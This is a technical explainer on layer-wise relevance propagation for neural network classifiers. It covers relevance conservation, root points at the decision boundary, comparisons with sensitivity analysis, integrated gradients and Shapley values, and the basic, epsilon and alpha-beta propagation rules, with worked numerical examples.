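# Layer-wise relevance propagation: how a classifier's prediction is divided among its inputs, measured from the point of maximal uncertainty

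## What does it mean to decompose a prediction into relevances?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a trained classifier. It starts from the number that the classifier outputs for one input, such as a photograph, and passes that number backward through the classifier's layers until every pixel has a share of it. A positive share counts as evidence for the class, and a negative share as evidence against it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder et al., 2015) introduced the method for two kinds of image classifier, neural networks and bag-of-words models. Bag-of-words models represent an image only by how strongly each of a fixed set of typical image patches is present.

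*Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks*, by Landecker, Thomure and colleagues, had already described a way of working backward from the output in 2013. Its method, contribution propagation, divides each node's contribution among its inputs in nonnegative fractions that add up to 1. Bach and colleagues wrote formulas for a wider range of classifiers, allowed negative fractions, and tied the result to the stated aim of measuring what moves a classifier away from the point of maximal uncertainty.

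The 2013 work already showed a practical reason to decompose predictions. Landecker and colleagues trained a network to tell chairs from dalmatians in photographs, and it classified 94 percent of the test images correctly on average. When they coloured each pixel by its contribution, they judged by eye that the background had contributed more than the animal or the chair in 5 of 60 test images, which the accuracy figure did not show.

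### The classifier and its score

Here, a classifier is a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), such as the brightness of n pixels, and returns one real number f(x), the score. Bach and colleagues set the threshold at zero, so a positive score means that the object is present and a negative score means that it is absent. If a classifier outputs a probability, subtracting 0.5 moves its threshold to zero. With many classes, each class has its own score, and an explanation concerns one class at a time. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of related methods, uses the logit (the number for a class before any conversion to a probability) as the score.

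In a neural network the function consists of many small units, called neurons, in successive layers. A neuron multiplies each value from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function g to the total:

aⱼ = g(bⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ)

The result aⱼ is the neuron's activation. A common choice for g is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, g(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive totals and sets negative ones to zero. The bottom layer is the input and the top layer is the score. Training sets the weights and biases. LRP runs on the trained network without changing them, and it needs no labels for individual pixels.

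The relevance Rᵢ is the share of the score that goes to input i. A heatmap shows these relevances as a colour for each pixel. Bach and colleagues first divide every relevance by the largest absolute relevance in the image, so that the values lie between −1 and 1. The colours therefore show proportions within one image, and a score of 0.1 can produce as vivid a heatmap as a score of 10. Bach and colleagues warn that this scaling can amplify noise if the image contains none of the classes, and they suggest dividing by the maximum over a set of images instead.

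### The linear case and the leftover bias

The easiest score to divide is a linear one:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the natural share of input i is the term wᵢxᵢ. Landecker and colleagues give an example with two inputs, both weights equal to 2 and no bias. For x = (3, −1), the terms are 6 and −2 and the score is 4. For x = (−1, 3), the score is again 4, but the terms are −2 and 6, so the positive contribution now comes from the second input instead of the first.

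If the classifier also has a bias of 1, the score for x = (3, −1) rises to 5, while the terms still add up to 4. The remaining 1 belongs to neither input, since the classifier adds it whatever their values are. In the extreme case of a classifier that always outputs 1, no input has any influence, yet if the shares have to add up to the score, that 1 must still be divided among the inputs.

Researchers have handled the leftover in different ways. In their linear example, Bach and colleagues divide it evenly, giving each input b/n. In their formulas for networks, the bias absorbs part of the relevance unless the user chooses to return that part to the inputs. Landecker and colleagues used a classifier without a bias to keep their pictures simple, which did not reduce accuracy (a version with a bias reached 93 percent). *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical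 review, describes FullGrad, a method that computes a separate contribution for the biases. Its practical implementation omits some of them, so it no longer accounts exactly for the score. The classifier does not dictate any of these choices, and each gives the inputs a different total.

With a ReLU between the inputs and the score, even the terms are no longer obvious. For example, f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives a score of 1 for the input (1, 1). Setting either input to zero lowers the score to 0, so each input looks responsible for the whole score, but giving each a share of 1 would make the shares sum to 2, twice the score. A deep network contains many such interactions, so dividing its score requires a procedure, and LRP does this one layer at a time.

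### Sensitivity analysis

An obvious alternative is to ask how strongly the score reacts to each input. Sensitivity analysis does this with the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes when xᵢ alone changes a little. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, give the common form

Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

and other authors use the absolute value instead of the square. In the two-input example the derivative is 2 for each input, so sensitivity analysis assigns 4 and 4 to x = (3, −1), and 4 and 4 again to x = (−1, 3). The difference between the two cases has vanished. The values also add up to 8, while the score is 4. In general they add up to the squared length of the gradient (the list of all the partial derivatives), and that number has no fixed relation to f(x): a bias of 100 would change the score a great deal and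 the sensitivities not at all.

Sensitivity analysis describes how the score varies as the input changes. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this with a photograph that a network correctly classifies as "rooster", in which yellow flowers cover part of the bird. Changing the flower pixels in the right way would uncover more of the rooster and probably raise the score, so these pixels get high sensitivity even though yellow flowers are not evidence of a rooster. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, report that the empty street in a picture of a scooter also has large sensitivity, because painting a motorbike-like shape there would raise the score.

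A decomposition also keeps the sign, which squaring or taking the absolute value removes. Samek, Wiegand and Müller applied LRP to a text that a network had correctly classified as medicine. Words such as "sickness" and "discomfort" received positive relevance, while "astronaut" and "Shuttle" received negative relevance because they were evidence for a newsgroup about space. The sensitivity heatmap for the same text did not show this difference.

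These examples come from developers of LRP, who had a stake in the contrast, but the distinction is sound, and it also limits what LRP can show. Derivatives are better suited to measuring how fragile a prediction is. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) recommends LRP more for auditing which variables a network relies on than for diagnosing the instability of a physical system. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) states that relevance describes how the output is shared among the inputs and leaves open how the output would respond if someone perturbed them. In the linear example, setting x₁ = 3 to zero lowers the score by exactly its share of 6. But in the ReLU example, if each input holds half of the score, removing either one still reduces the score to zero.

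### Why adding up is not enough

The basic requirement on a decomposition is that the relevances sum to the score:

R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ = f(x)

LRP extends this to every layer, so that the relevances of the neurons in any one layer also add up to f(x). Bach and colleagues call this a conservation law, and Montavon and colleagues compare it to electric current, which divides at each junction of a circuit without any being lost. (Biases break the equality in practice, as above, unless their part is counted or handed back.)

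Because relevances add up, we can pool them. The relevances of a pixel's red, green and blue values sum to the relevance of the pixel, and those of all pixels inside a box sum to the relevance of the box. Samek, Montavon and colleagues describe a comparison of the relevance inside and outside the box around the labelled object for twenty classes of photograph. Most of the relevance lay inside the box for "airplane" and "sheep", while the surroundings mattered much more for "chair" and "sofa".

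But the requirement is a single equation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 relevances to determine, and one equation leaves almost all of their freedom intact. Bach and colleagues show the consequence with a linear classifier. One way to satisfy the equation is to divide the score in proportion to the absolute size of each term:

Rᵢ = f(x) · |wᵢxᵢ| / (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|)

(If all the terms are zero, each input gets b/n.) Another is to keep each term with its sign and add an equal part of the bias:

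Rᵢ = b/n + wᵢxᵢ

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, add two deliberately useless schemes, equal shares for all pixels and everything on the first pixel. For the example with bias 1 and x = (3, −1), where the terms are 6 and −2 and the score is 5, the four schemes give:

| Scheme | R₁ | R₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
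| In proportion to absolute size | 3.75 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Signed term plus part of the bias | 6.5 | −1.5 | 5 |
| Equal shares | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Everything on the first input | 5 | 0 | 5 |

All four sums are correct. The absolute-size scheme gives x₂ a positive relevance, although x₂ lowered the score by 2, because its formula gives every relevance the same sign as the score. With x = (1, −3), the terms become 2 and −6 and the score is −3. The scheme returns −0.75 and −2.25, so x₁ appears as evidence against the class even though it raised the score. Bach and colleagues consider it unrealistic for many classification problems that all relevances share the score's sign. The signed scheme gives 2.5 and −5.5 for the same input, which lets one pixel count for the class and another against it.

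The signed scheme has a weakness too, because adding a share of the bias to an input's term can turn weak evidence against the class into evidence for it. If x₂ were −0.1, its term would be −0.2, but its half of the bias would raise that to +0.3, even though the bias doesn't depend on x₂.

Not everyone agrees that inputs should be able to count against a prediction, and the choice depends on what a score of zero means. Montavon, Bach and colleagues, in the 2015 paper with the two useless schemes, ask for heatmaps without negative values. They have in mind a function that is never negative and measures how much of an object an image contains. A score of zero then means that there is no object, so the heatmap should be empty rather than contain positive and negative relevances that cancel. The absolute-size scheme meets the requirement of no negative values whenever the score is positive, but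 the signed scheme does not.

Bach and colleagues define LRP as "a set of constraints that the solution should satisfy" rather than as a formula, and they explicitly allow different algorithms with different results. Total relevance must stay the same from layer to layer, and each neuron must pass down exactly as much relevance as it receives. They also suggest an optional constraint, which still leaves the exact values undetermined: when several inputs push a neuron of positive relevance upward, an input that pushes harder should not receive a smaller share.

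Two different heatmaps of the same prediction can both be correct applications of LRP. Gibaru and Nyiri compared LRP rules on the image network VGG-16. All the rules conserved the score up to rounding error, once they counted the part that goes to the biases, but the heatmaps differed in their signs, in how well they located the object and in how much they depended on the class. Sarpong and Commey conclude more generally that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should state the ones they make. For LRP, that means at least naming the rule used in each layer.

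LRP also assumes that the total to be divided is f(x) itself, which amounts to measuring the score from zero. Bach and colleagues chose zero because, with the threshold placed there, it marks the state of maximal uncertainty, where the classifier favours neither answer. Many other attribution methods use a baseline, such as a black image, and divide the difference between the score for x and the score for the baseline. The requirement that the attributions add up to this difference is called completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) reports that adding completeness to its axioms without any baseline leads to a contradiction. LRP needs no second image.

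## Why measure relevance from the point of maximal uncertainty?

If relevances have to add up to the score, every explanation counts from a score of zero. Bach and colleagues justify this starting point with an argument about classification. With the threshold at zero, the classifier answers "present" above it and "absent" below it, and for an input x₀ with f(x₀) = 0 it favours neither answer. Bach and colleagues call the set of all such inputs the state of maximal uncertainty, and each input in it is a root point. Someone who asks why a classifier labelled a photograph "cat" wants to know why it did not return "no cat". The natural comparison is an input that leaves the classifier undecided, so the explanation should account for the difference

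f(x) − f(x₀)

Because f(x₀) is zero, the difference f(x) − f(x₀) equals f(x). Dividing this score among the pixels therefore shows which of them moved the classifier away from indecision. Samek, Wiegand and Müller write that LRP "explains predictions relative to the state of maximum uncertainty".

The threshold determines which inputs leave the classifier undecided, but that doesn't mean an explanation should start from them. A person could just as well ask how the photograph differs from an empty one or a typical one.

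A prediction can also be maximally uncertain for different reasons. With f(x) = 2x₁ + 2x₂, the inputs (0, 0) and (3, −3) both score zero. The input (0, 0) contains no evidence for either class, while (3, −3) contains strong evidence for both, which cancels out.

Researchers also speak of uncertainty about a model's parameters, which is a separate matter. These weights and biases would have come out differently with other training data or other random starting values. Suppose someone trains ten networks to tell fours from nines. If all ten give a sloppy digit a score near zero, the digit is close to the state of maximal uncertainty even though the scores are similar. If five networks give another digit a score of 8 and five give it −8, every score is far from maximal uncertainty, but the answer depends on which network is used. LRP takes one trained network as given, so large relevances don't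 show that a retrained network would return the same answer.

### Where the zero comes from

The difference f(x) − f(x₀) equals f(x) only because the score is set by convention to zero at the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021), for example, defines a classifier with an arbitrary threshold t and then sets t to zero "without loss of generality". Subtracting t from every score moves the boundary to zero without changing any answers.

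Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.3 of containing a cat and therefore returns "no cat". Relevances that added up to 0.3 would, on balance, be evidence for a cat, because they would be measured from a probability of 0, where the classifier is certain there is no cat. Measuring from 0.5, the point of maximal uncertainty, changes the total to −0.2, which matches the answer. For a photograph with a probability of 0.9, the total falls from 0.9 to 0.4.

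In a linear classifier, moving the threshold changes the bias but none of the terms wᵢxᵢ. The part of the score that belongs to no input therefore depends on the convention for where to set the threshold.

Setting zero at maximal uncertainty doesn't fix the unit of relevance either. Both p − 0.5 and the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are zero at a probability of 0.5, but at p = 0.9 the first is 0.4 and the second is about 2.2. The total relevance divided among the inputs therefore depends on the scale used.

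The argument also assumes that the classifier is least certain exactly where its answer changes, which need not be true. A screening test may flag every patient with a probability of disease above 0.1, because missing a disease does more harm than a false alarm. A patient with a probability of 0.3 is 0.2 above this decision boundary and 0.2 below 0.5, the point of maximal uncertainty. The relevances of this patient's inputs add up to a positive number if measured from the boundary, but to a negative one if measured from 0.5. Explaining why the test flagged the patient therefore requires measuring relevance from the boundary.

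### The Taylor-type decomposition

To divide the difference among the inputs, Bach and colleagues first consider a Taylor expansion. It approximates a function near a chosen point by its value there plus, for each input, the slope at that point times the distance from it:

f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + Σᵢ (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x₀)

If x₀ is a root point, the term f(x₀) vanishes, and each of the other terms becomes a relevance:

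Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x₀)

The Taylor-type decomposition assigns relevance to an input if the input's value differs from its value at the root point and the score responds to changes in the input at that point.

The classifier f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂²/2 − 1.5 gives the input x = (3, 3) a score of 3 + 4.5 − 1.5 = 6. The nearest root point is (1, 1), where the score is 1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0. The derivatives of f are 1 and x₂, so both equal 1 at the root point. Each input is 2 above its value there, which gives R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 2. These sum to 4, although the score is 6. The remaining 2 is the remainder of the approximation, which is nonzero because the score curves upward as x₂ grows.

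Bach and colleagues recommend a root point close to x to keep the remainder small, but a nearby root does not guarantee a small remainder. The point (−3, 3) is also a root of this classifier, at a distance of 6 from x compared with about 2.8 for the nearer root. The derivatives there are 1 and 3, so the relevances are 6 and 0, which account for the whole score and leave no remainder. The second input's relevance is 0 because that input has the same value at both x and the root.

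With a linear classifier there is no remainder, and the freedom in choosing x₀ becomes easier to see. The earlier example was f(x) = 1 + 2x₁ + 2x₂ with x = (3, −1) and a score of 5. Each of the four ways of dividing that score corresponds to a root point:

| Root point | R₁ | R₂ | Same result as |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.125, −1.625) | 3.75 | 1.25 | In proportion to absolute size |
| (−0.25, −0.25) | 6.5 | −1.5 | Signed term plus part of the bias |
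| (1.75, −2.25), the nearest | 2.5 | 2.5 | Equal shares |
| (0.5, −1) | 5 | 0 | Everything on the first input |

For any linear classifier without zero weights, every division whose relevances Rᵢ add up to the score has its own root point, with x₀ᵢ = xᵢ − Rᵢ/wᵢ. Requiring f(x₀) = 0 therefore rules out no division that conservation allows. The meaning of an explanation "relative to maximal uncertainty" depends on which undecided input someone compares x with.

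Measuring relevance from the nearest root conflicts with another aim of Bach and colleagues, which is to mark evidence against the class with negative relevance. Montavon, Bach and colleagues point out that, for a smooth function of unrestricted inputs, the gradient at the nearest root x₀ has the same direction as x − x₀. Each input's relevance is the product of its components in these two vectors, so when the score is positive, no relevance can be negative. This suits their call for heatmaps without negative values. In the table, however, the nearest root gives x₂ a relevance of +2.5, although its term lowered the score by 2.

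### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

Finding a root point is harder than computing the gradient at x. But Bach and colleagues argue that the gradient at x cannot replace the gradient at a root point, because it may not point towards the decision boundary.

In the curved example, the derivatives at x = (3, 3) are 1 and 3, so the direction of steepest descent lowers x₂ three times as fast as x₁. Along a straight line in that direction, the score falls from 6 to about 0.44 and then rises again without reaching zero. The nearest root lies in a different direction, in which both inputs fall equally. Someone who read the gradient at x as an explanation would overestimate the importance of x₂.

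Bach and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a drawing of two groups of points separated by a curved boundary. The gradient at the chosen point has a large component in an irrelevant direction, while the closest points of the other class lie in a very different direction. Following the gradient may lead to a distant part of the boundary, or to a low point of the score still on the same side.

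In the rooster photograph, changing the yellow flowers could raise the score, but the flowers do not help to explain why the score is already above zero. The LRP heatmap in Samek, Wiegand and Müller puts the relevance on the rooster's red comb and wattle. (The network chooses among many classes, where a score of zero needs its own interpretation.) Montavon, Samek and Müller express the contrast as two questions: "what makes this image a car?" for decomposition, and "what makes this image more/less a car?" for sensitivity analysis.

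The Taylor-type decomposition still relies on a single gradient, taken at the boundary, so the effect of any change in slope between the boundary and x ends up in the remainder.

### Blank inputs and average predictions

Other attribution methods start from other reference points. For the curved example with a score of 6, the choice changes the total:

| Reference | Score there | Total to divide | Question |
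|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided input | 0 | 6 | Why "present" instead of "absent"? |
| Blank input (0, 0) | −1.5 | 7.5 | What does the content add to an empty input? |
| Average over a data set, assumed to be 2 | 2 | 4 | Why is the score higher than usual? |

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, make the case for the blank input. People who blame an event on a cause, they argue, implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. For an image network, they model this absence with a black image. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the blank input x′ to x and averages the derivatives along the way:

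Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the derivative for x₁ is 1 throughout, and the derivative for x₂ rises evenly from 0 to 3, with an average of 1.5. The relevances are therefore 3 and 4.5. They add up to 7.5 with no remainder because the method averages each derivative over the whole path instead of using its value at one end.

Sundararajan and colleagues also recommend a reference input with a near-zero output, so that the attributions add up to roughly the output itself. But their zero has a different meaning from the zero Bach and colleagues use. The function in integrated gradients returns a number between 0 and 1, such as a probability. For a two-way classifier, a probability near zero is a confident prediction that the class is absent, while a probability of 0.5 means the classifier is undecided.

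A blank input is easy to construct and inspect. But where x and the reference have the same value, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, so black pixels can never receive relevance when the reference is black. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) demonstrates this on a network for photographs and proposes using many images from a data set as references instead. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) adds that a black image is an outlier for most trained networks, as is an image of random noise, another common reference.

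Outside images, a "blank" input may have no meaning. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a linear model with gender as one of its inputs. If the reference is all zeros, being male has an attribution of zero under one numerical coding and −10 under another, although the person and the prediction are the same. Using average values as the reference removes this dependence.

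Shapley-value methods usually measure each input's contribution from an average prediction. They reveal the inputs one at a time, record how much each one changes the expected prediction, and average these changes over all possible orders. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the widely used version SHAP, starts from the average prediction, the value one would predict without knowing any of the inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) argues that this starting point is more intuitive than a single reference input, which can be arbitrary. The paper uses a model that predicts salaries as an example. The average is appealing there because most people who ask about a predicted salary want to know why it is higher or lower than usual.

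Measuring relevance from the average score can give a misleading impression of a classification. Suppose a classifier for a rare disease has an average score of −4 and gives one patient a score of −1. The patient's relevances add up to +3 relative to the average, although the classifier returned "healthy", and to −1 relative to the boundary. A doctor would use the average to find out why this patient looks more worrying than most, and the boundary to find out why the classifier returned "healthy".

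The average also depends on the data set used and on how the method fills in missing inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, report that different versions of the Shapley value give very different results, and that some assign relevance to inputs the model does not use. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that choosing between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attributions.

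Some work on Shapley values also places the reference at the decision boundary. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) treats an input as missing when the model gives its user no information for making a choice, and concludes that the reference should lie where the model is neutral. As with the Taylor-type decomposition, the difficulty is that even a single-layer network has infinitely many neutral inputs. The paper's algorithm chooses one using the distribution of each input in the data.

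*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) proposes a slightly different condition, that the value replacing a missing input should carry no information about the class. It gives the example of a film review, "plot is fun but confusing", which a language model classified as negative. To measure the effect of "plot", a Shapley method compares versions of the sentence with and without it. But in the variant "plot is fun but brief", replacing "plot" with "practice" raises the probability of a negative review from 0.03 to 0.51. The replacement adds evidence of its own, which the method attributes to "plot". Lu's condition is that the probability of the class given the replacement should equal the overall frequency of the class. If 90 percent of reviews are negative, an uninformative word leaves the probability at 0.9, so it gives maximal uncertainty only when both classes are equally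 common.

For a two-way decision, the boundary is the best-justified reference point because the answer changes there. In practice, however, a suitable root point on the boundary has to be found, whereas a black image or an average is readily available.

### Searching for a root point

Bach and colleagues propose two ways to find a root, a point where f is zero. One is a line search between the input x and a second input x′, for instance from unlabelled test data, whose score has the opposite sign. If f is continuous, it must be zero somewhere on the line between them, and repeatedly halving the interval locates such a point. Each x′ yields one root, and one can keep the root with the smallest Taylor remainder or average over several with small remainders.

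The alternative is to look for the nearest root directly, by solving

minimise ‖ξ − x‖² subject to f(ξ) = 0

where ξ ranges over the permitted inputs. Montavon, Bach and colleagues describe this as slow for large networks, because it evaluates the network and its gradient again and again. It may also fail to find a solution, since the problem can be non-convex.

Even a successful search can end at a useless point because, as Bach and colleagues warn, a root near x may look identical to x. Small, carefully chosen pixel changes that a person doesn't notice can alter a deep network's answer. The difference x − x₀ is then a faint pattern of noise, and the heatmap shows mainly where that noise lies. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same point about reference inputs in general. Someone could alter a picture of a microscope imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" is zero, but attributions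 measured from that picture would include artefacts of the alteration.

Roots can also be too far from x. Natural photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so even the closest photograph of another class is usually far from x. A point on the line between the two resembles a double exposure, and the network's slopes there may have little to do with how it treats real photographs.

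For a picture of a building, Montavon, Bach and colleagues describe a good root point as the same picture with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged. The difference x − x₀ would then contain only the building. But other pictures can also satisfy f(x₀) = 0, and the nearest root need not resemble this one.

They also tested the nearest-root approach on a small network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons. Its inputs were pairs of handwritten digits, and its target output was 100 if one of them was a digit from 0 to 3, and 0 otherwise. An output of zero therefore meant "absent", not "undecided". They accepted the nearest point with less than a tenth of the original score instead of requiring an exact root. Most of the relevance in the heatmaps was on the correct digit, but the total relevance was much less than the score.

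One family of networks has a convenient root. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number. Montavon, Samek and Müller show that one can therefore shrink x almost to zero, where the score vanishes but the slopes are still those at x. The relevances become

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

This is gradient times input, and here it adds up exactly to the score. The reference is in effect the all-zero input, where every class scores zero, so the blank input is also the undecided one. This no longer holds if the model has biases.

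Bach and colleagues demonstrated the method with hand-picked references on a network that classified 98.25 percent of handwritten test digits correctly. When a 7 was compared with a blank tile, the horizontal bar at the top received the most relevance. When a 2 was compared with the most similar 6, part of the evidence for "2" lay where the left-hand arc of the 6 was missing. A blank tile could not have shown this, because the 2 and the tile are both empty there. Neither reference necessarily scores exactly zero, so these examples show how the reference affects the heatmap more than they show relevance measured from the decision boundary.

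LRP does not need to search for a root point, because the total it divides, f(x), is already measured from the decision boundary. Deep Taylor decomposition later reintroduced root points for individual neurons, where they are much easier to find.

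## How does relevance pass backward through a feedforward network?

A feedforward network computes its score in one direction, from the inputs through each layer to the output. LRP first runs this computation, the forward pass, and stores every activation. It then works back from the output:

1. Choose the score to explain and make it the relevance of its output neuron. All other output neurons get a relevance of zero.
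2. Split the relevance Rⱼ of each neuron j into messages Rᵢ←ⱼ, one for each neuron i that feeds into it.
3. Add up the messages that arrive at each neuron i. The sum is its relevance Rᵢ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 one layer further down, until the inputs have their relevances.

In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues start propagating relevance from the score before any conversion to a probability. If the network's answer is wrong, they suggest starting from the score of the correct class to find which inputs supported that class.

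Step 2 doesn't fix how to split the relevance. Bach and colleagues require only that the messages a neuron sends add up to the relevance it has:

Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ

This condition on single neurons is enough to conserve the total. To see why, add it up over all neurons j in a layer:

Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σⱼ Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ

The first equality is the condition itself, the second changes only the order of addition, and the third is step 3. The same argument holds for every pair of layers, so the relevances of the inputs add up to f(x). A layer's total can also be preserved when the condition fails. For example, two neurons with relevances 3 and −1 could send messages totalling 2 and 0 respectively, which would keep the layer's total at 2 even though neither neuron passed on exactly its own relevance.

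### The basic rule

In the forward pass, neuron i contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to neuron j, whose total before the activation function is zⱼ = bⱼ + Σᵢ zᵢⱼ. (In the bottom layer, the activations aᵢ are the inputs xᵢ.) For an output neuron without a bias, the score is simply the sum of these contributions, so each contribution can serve as its own message. Further down, a neuron's relevance Rⱼ usually differs from its total zⱼ, because it also depends on how the layers above used the neuron. The basic rule keeps the proportions of the contributions and rescales them to add up to Rⱼ:

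Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Without a bias, the fractions zᵢⱼ / zⱼ sum to 1, and the rule conserves relevance.

The activation function g doesn't appear in this formula. Bach and colleagues point out that g affects the relevance Rⱼ that a neuron receives, but not how the neuron divides it. In practice, relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged. Bach and colleagues defend using the contributions zᵢⱼ for ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent, two functions that never decrease and equal zero at zero.

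A network with two inputs and two hidden ReLU neurons is small enough to work through by hand. It has no biases, and its input is x = (1, 2). The first hidden neuron has weights 2 and −0.5, the second has weights −1 and 1, and the output neuron has weights 3 and −1:

h₁ = max(0, 2·1 − 0.5·2) = 1

h₂ = max(0, −1·1 + 1·2) = 1

f(x) = 3·1 − 1·1 = 2

The output neuron sends 3 to h₁ and −1 to h₂. The two hidden neurons then divide these amounts between the inputs:

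| Hidden neuron | Its relevance | Message to x₁ | Message to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| h₂ | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Sum | 2 | 7 | −5 |

The message of +1 from h₂ to x₁ is positive because x₁ lowers h₂ and h₂ lowers the score, so x₁ raises the score by this route.

The relevances, 7 and −5, are both larger in size than the score of 2, but their signs are right. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the score to −2, and setting x₂ to zero raises it to 6. In both cases the score changes by 4, less than either relevance in size, because setting either input to zero switches off one of the hidden neurons.

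### How biases and the stabiliser absorb relevance

With a bias, the messages to the inputs no longer add up to Rⱼ:

Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ)

Suppose h₁ in the example had a bias of 1. Its activation would rise to 2 and the score to 5. The inputs would still get 7 and −5, which add up to 2, and the bias would get the other 3. With a bias of −0.5, the score would be only 0.5. The inputs would again get 2 in total, and the bias would get −1.5. A negative bias can therefore leave the inputs with more total relevance than the score itself.

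The basic rule has another problem when large contributions cancel. If a neuron receives 10 and −9.9, its total is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 turns into messages of 100 and −99. Bach and colleagues prevent this with the epsilon rule, which uses a small positive number ε, the stabiliser, to move the divisor away from zero:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

Here a total of zero counts as positive. With ε = 1, the messages shrink to about 9.1 and −9. They add up to about 0.09, so the stabiliser has absorbed 91 percent of the relevance. Without a bias, a neuron passes on the fraction |zⱼ| / (|zⱼ| + ε), so with ε = 1 a neuron with a total of 100 would lose only about 1 percent. The epsilon rule mostly removes relevance from neurons whose inputs are weak or cancel out. If ε is very large, almost nothing reaches the inputs.

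In the small network, ε = 1 changes the output neuron's divisor from 2 to 3 and each hidden neuron's divisor from 1 to 2. Two thirds of the relevance passes through the top layer and half of that passes through the next, so the inputs get a third of their earlier relevances, about 2.33 and −1.67. These sum to 0.67 instead of 2. The proportions stay the same because both hidden neurons have the same total, so a heatmap scaled to its largest value would look identical. The epsilon rule changes the scaled heatmap only when some neurons lose a larger fraction than others. A value of 1 is very large for such a small network. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), which tested explanation methods on a visual question-answering task, used 0.001.

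The danger of exploding messages is smaller in ReLU networks than the formula suggests. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show that the danger depends on the ratio of a neuron's activation to its total, g(zⱼ)/zⱼ. For an active ReLU neuron this ratio is 1. If the neuron with total 0.1 feeds the score through a weight of 1, its relevance under the basic rule is only 0.1, and its messages are 10 and −9.9.

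The ratio can become very large for activation functions that are not zero at zero. The sigmoid function, g(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), turns a total of 0.01 into an activation of about 0.5, which makes the ratio about 50. Ancona and colleagues trained four convolutional networks on handwritten digits, each with a different activation function. Each network classified between 98.6 and 99.1 percent of the test digits correctly. With the sigmoid and a similar function, softplus, the epsilon rule concentrated the relevance on a few pixels and produced no meaningful heatmaps. Ancona and colleagues suspect that the large ratios are the cause.

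### Treating positive and negative contributions separately

Bach and colleagues also propose a rule that needs no stabiliser. It adds up a neuron's positive contributions zᵢⱼ⁺ and its negative contributions zᵢⱼ⁻ separately, including the positive or negative part of the bias, to give two totals zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻. In the notation of most later papers, the alpha-beta rule is

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

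Contributions of opposite sign can no longer cancel in a divisor. With α = 2 and β = 1, the neuron that receives 10 and −9.9 turns a relevance of 1 into messages of 2 and −1.

The original notation, from Bach and colleagues, has a plus sign in front of β and requires α + β = 1. The later notation describes the same rules with the sign of β reversed, so its α = 2, β = 1 is α = 2, β = −1 in the original. Confusing the two changes the explanation. The ratio zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻ is positive, because both numbers are negative, so a positive β in the original notation gives inputs credit for lowering a neuron's value. Bach and colleagues use α = β = 1/2 to illustrate conservation. In the small network, these values would give both inputs a relevance of 1, although x₂ lowers the score. Both conventions remain in use. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) has α + β = 1, while Samek and colleagues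 have α − β = 1, as does *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026), a biological application. The values below follow the later convention.

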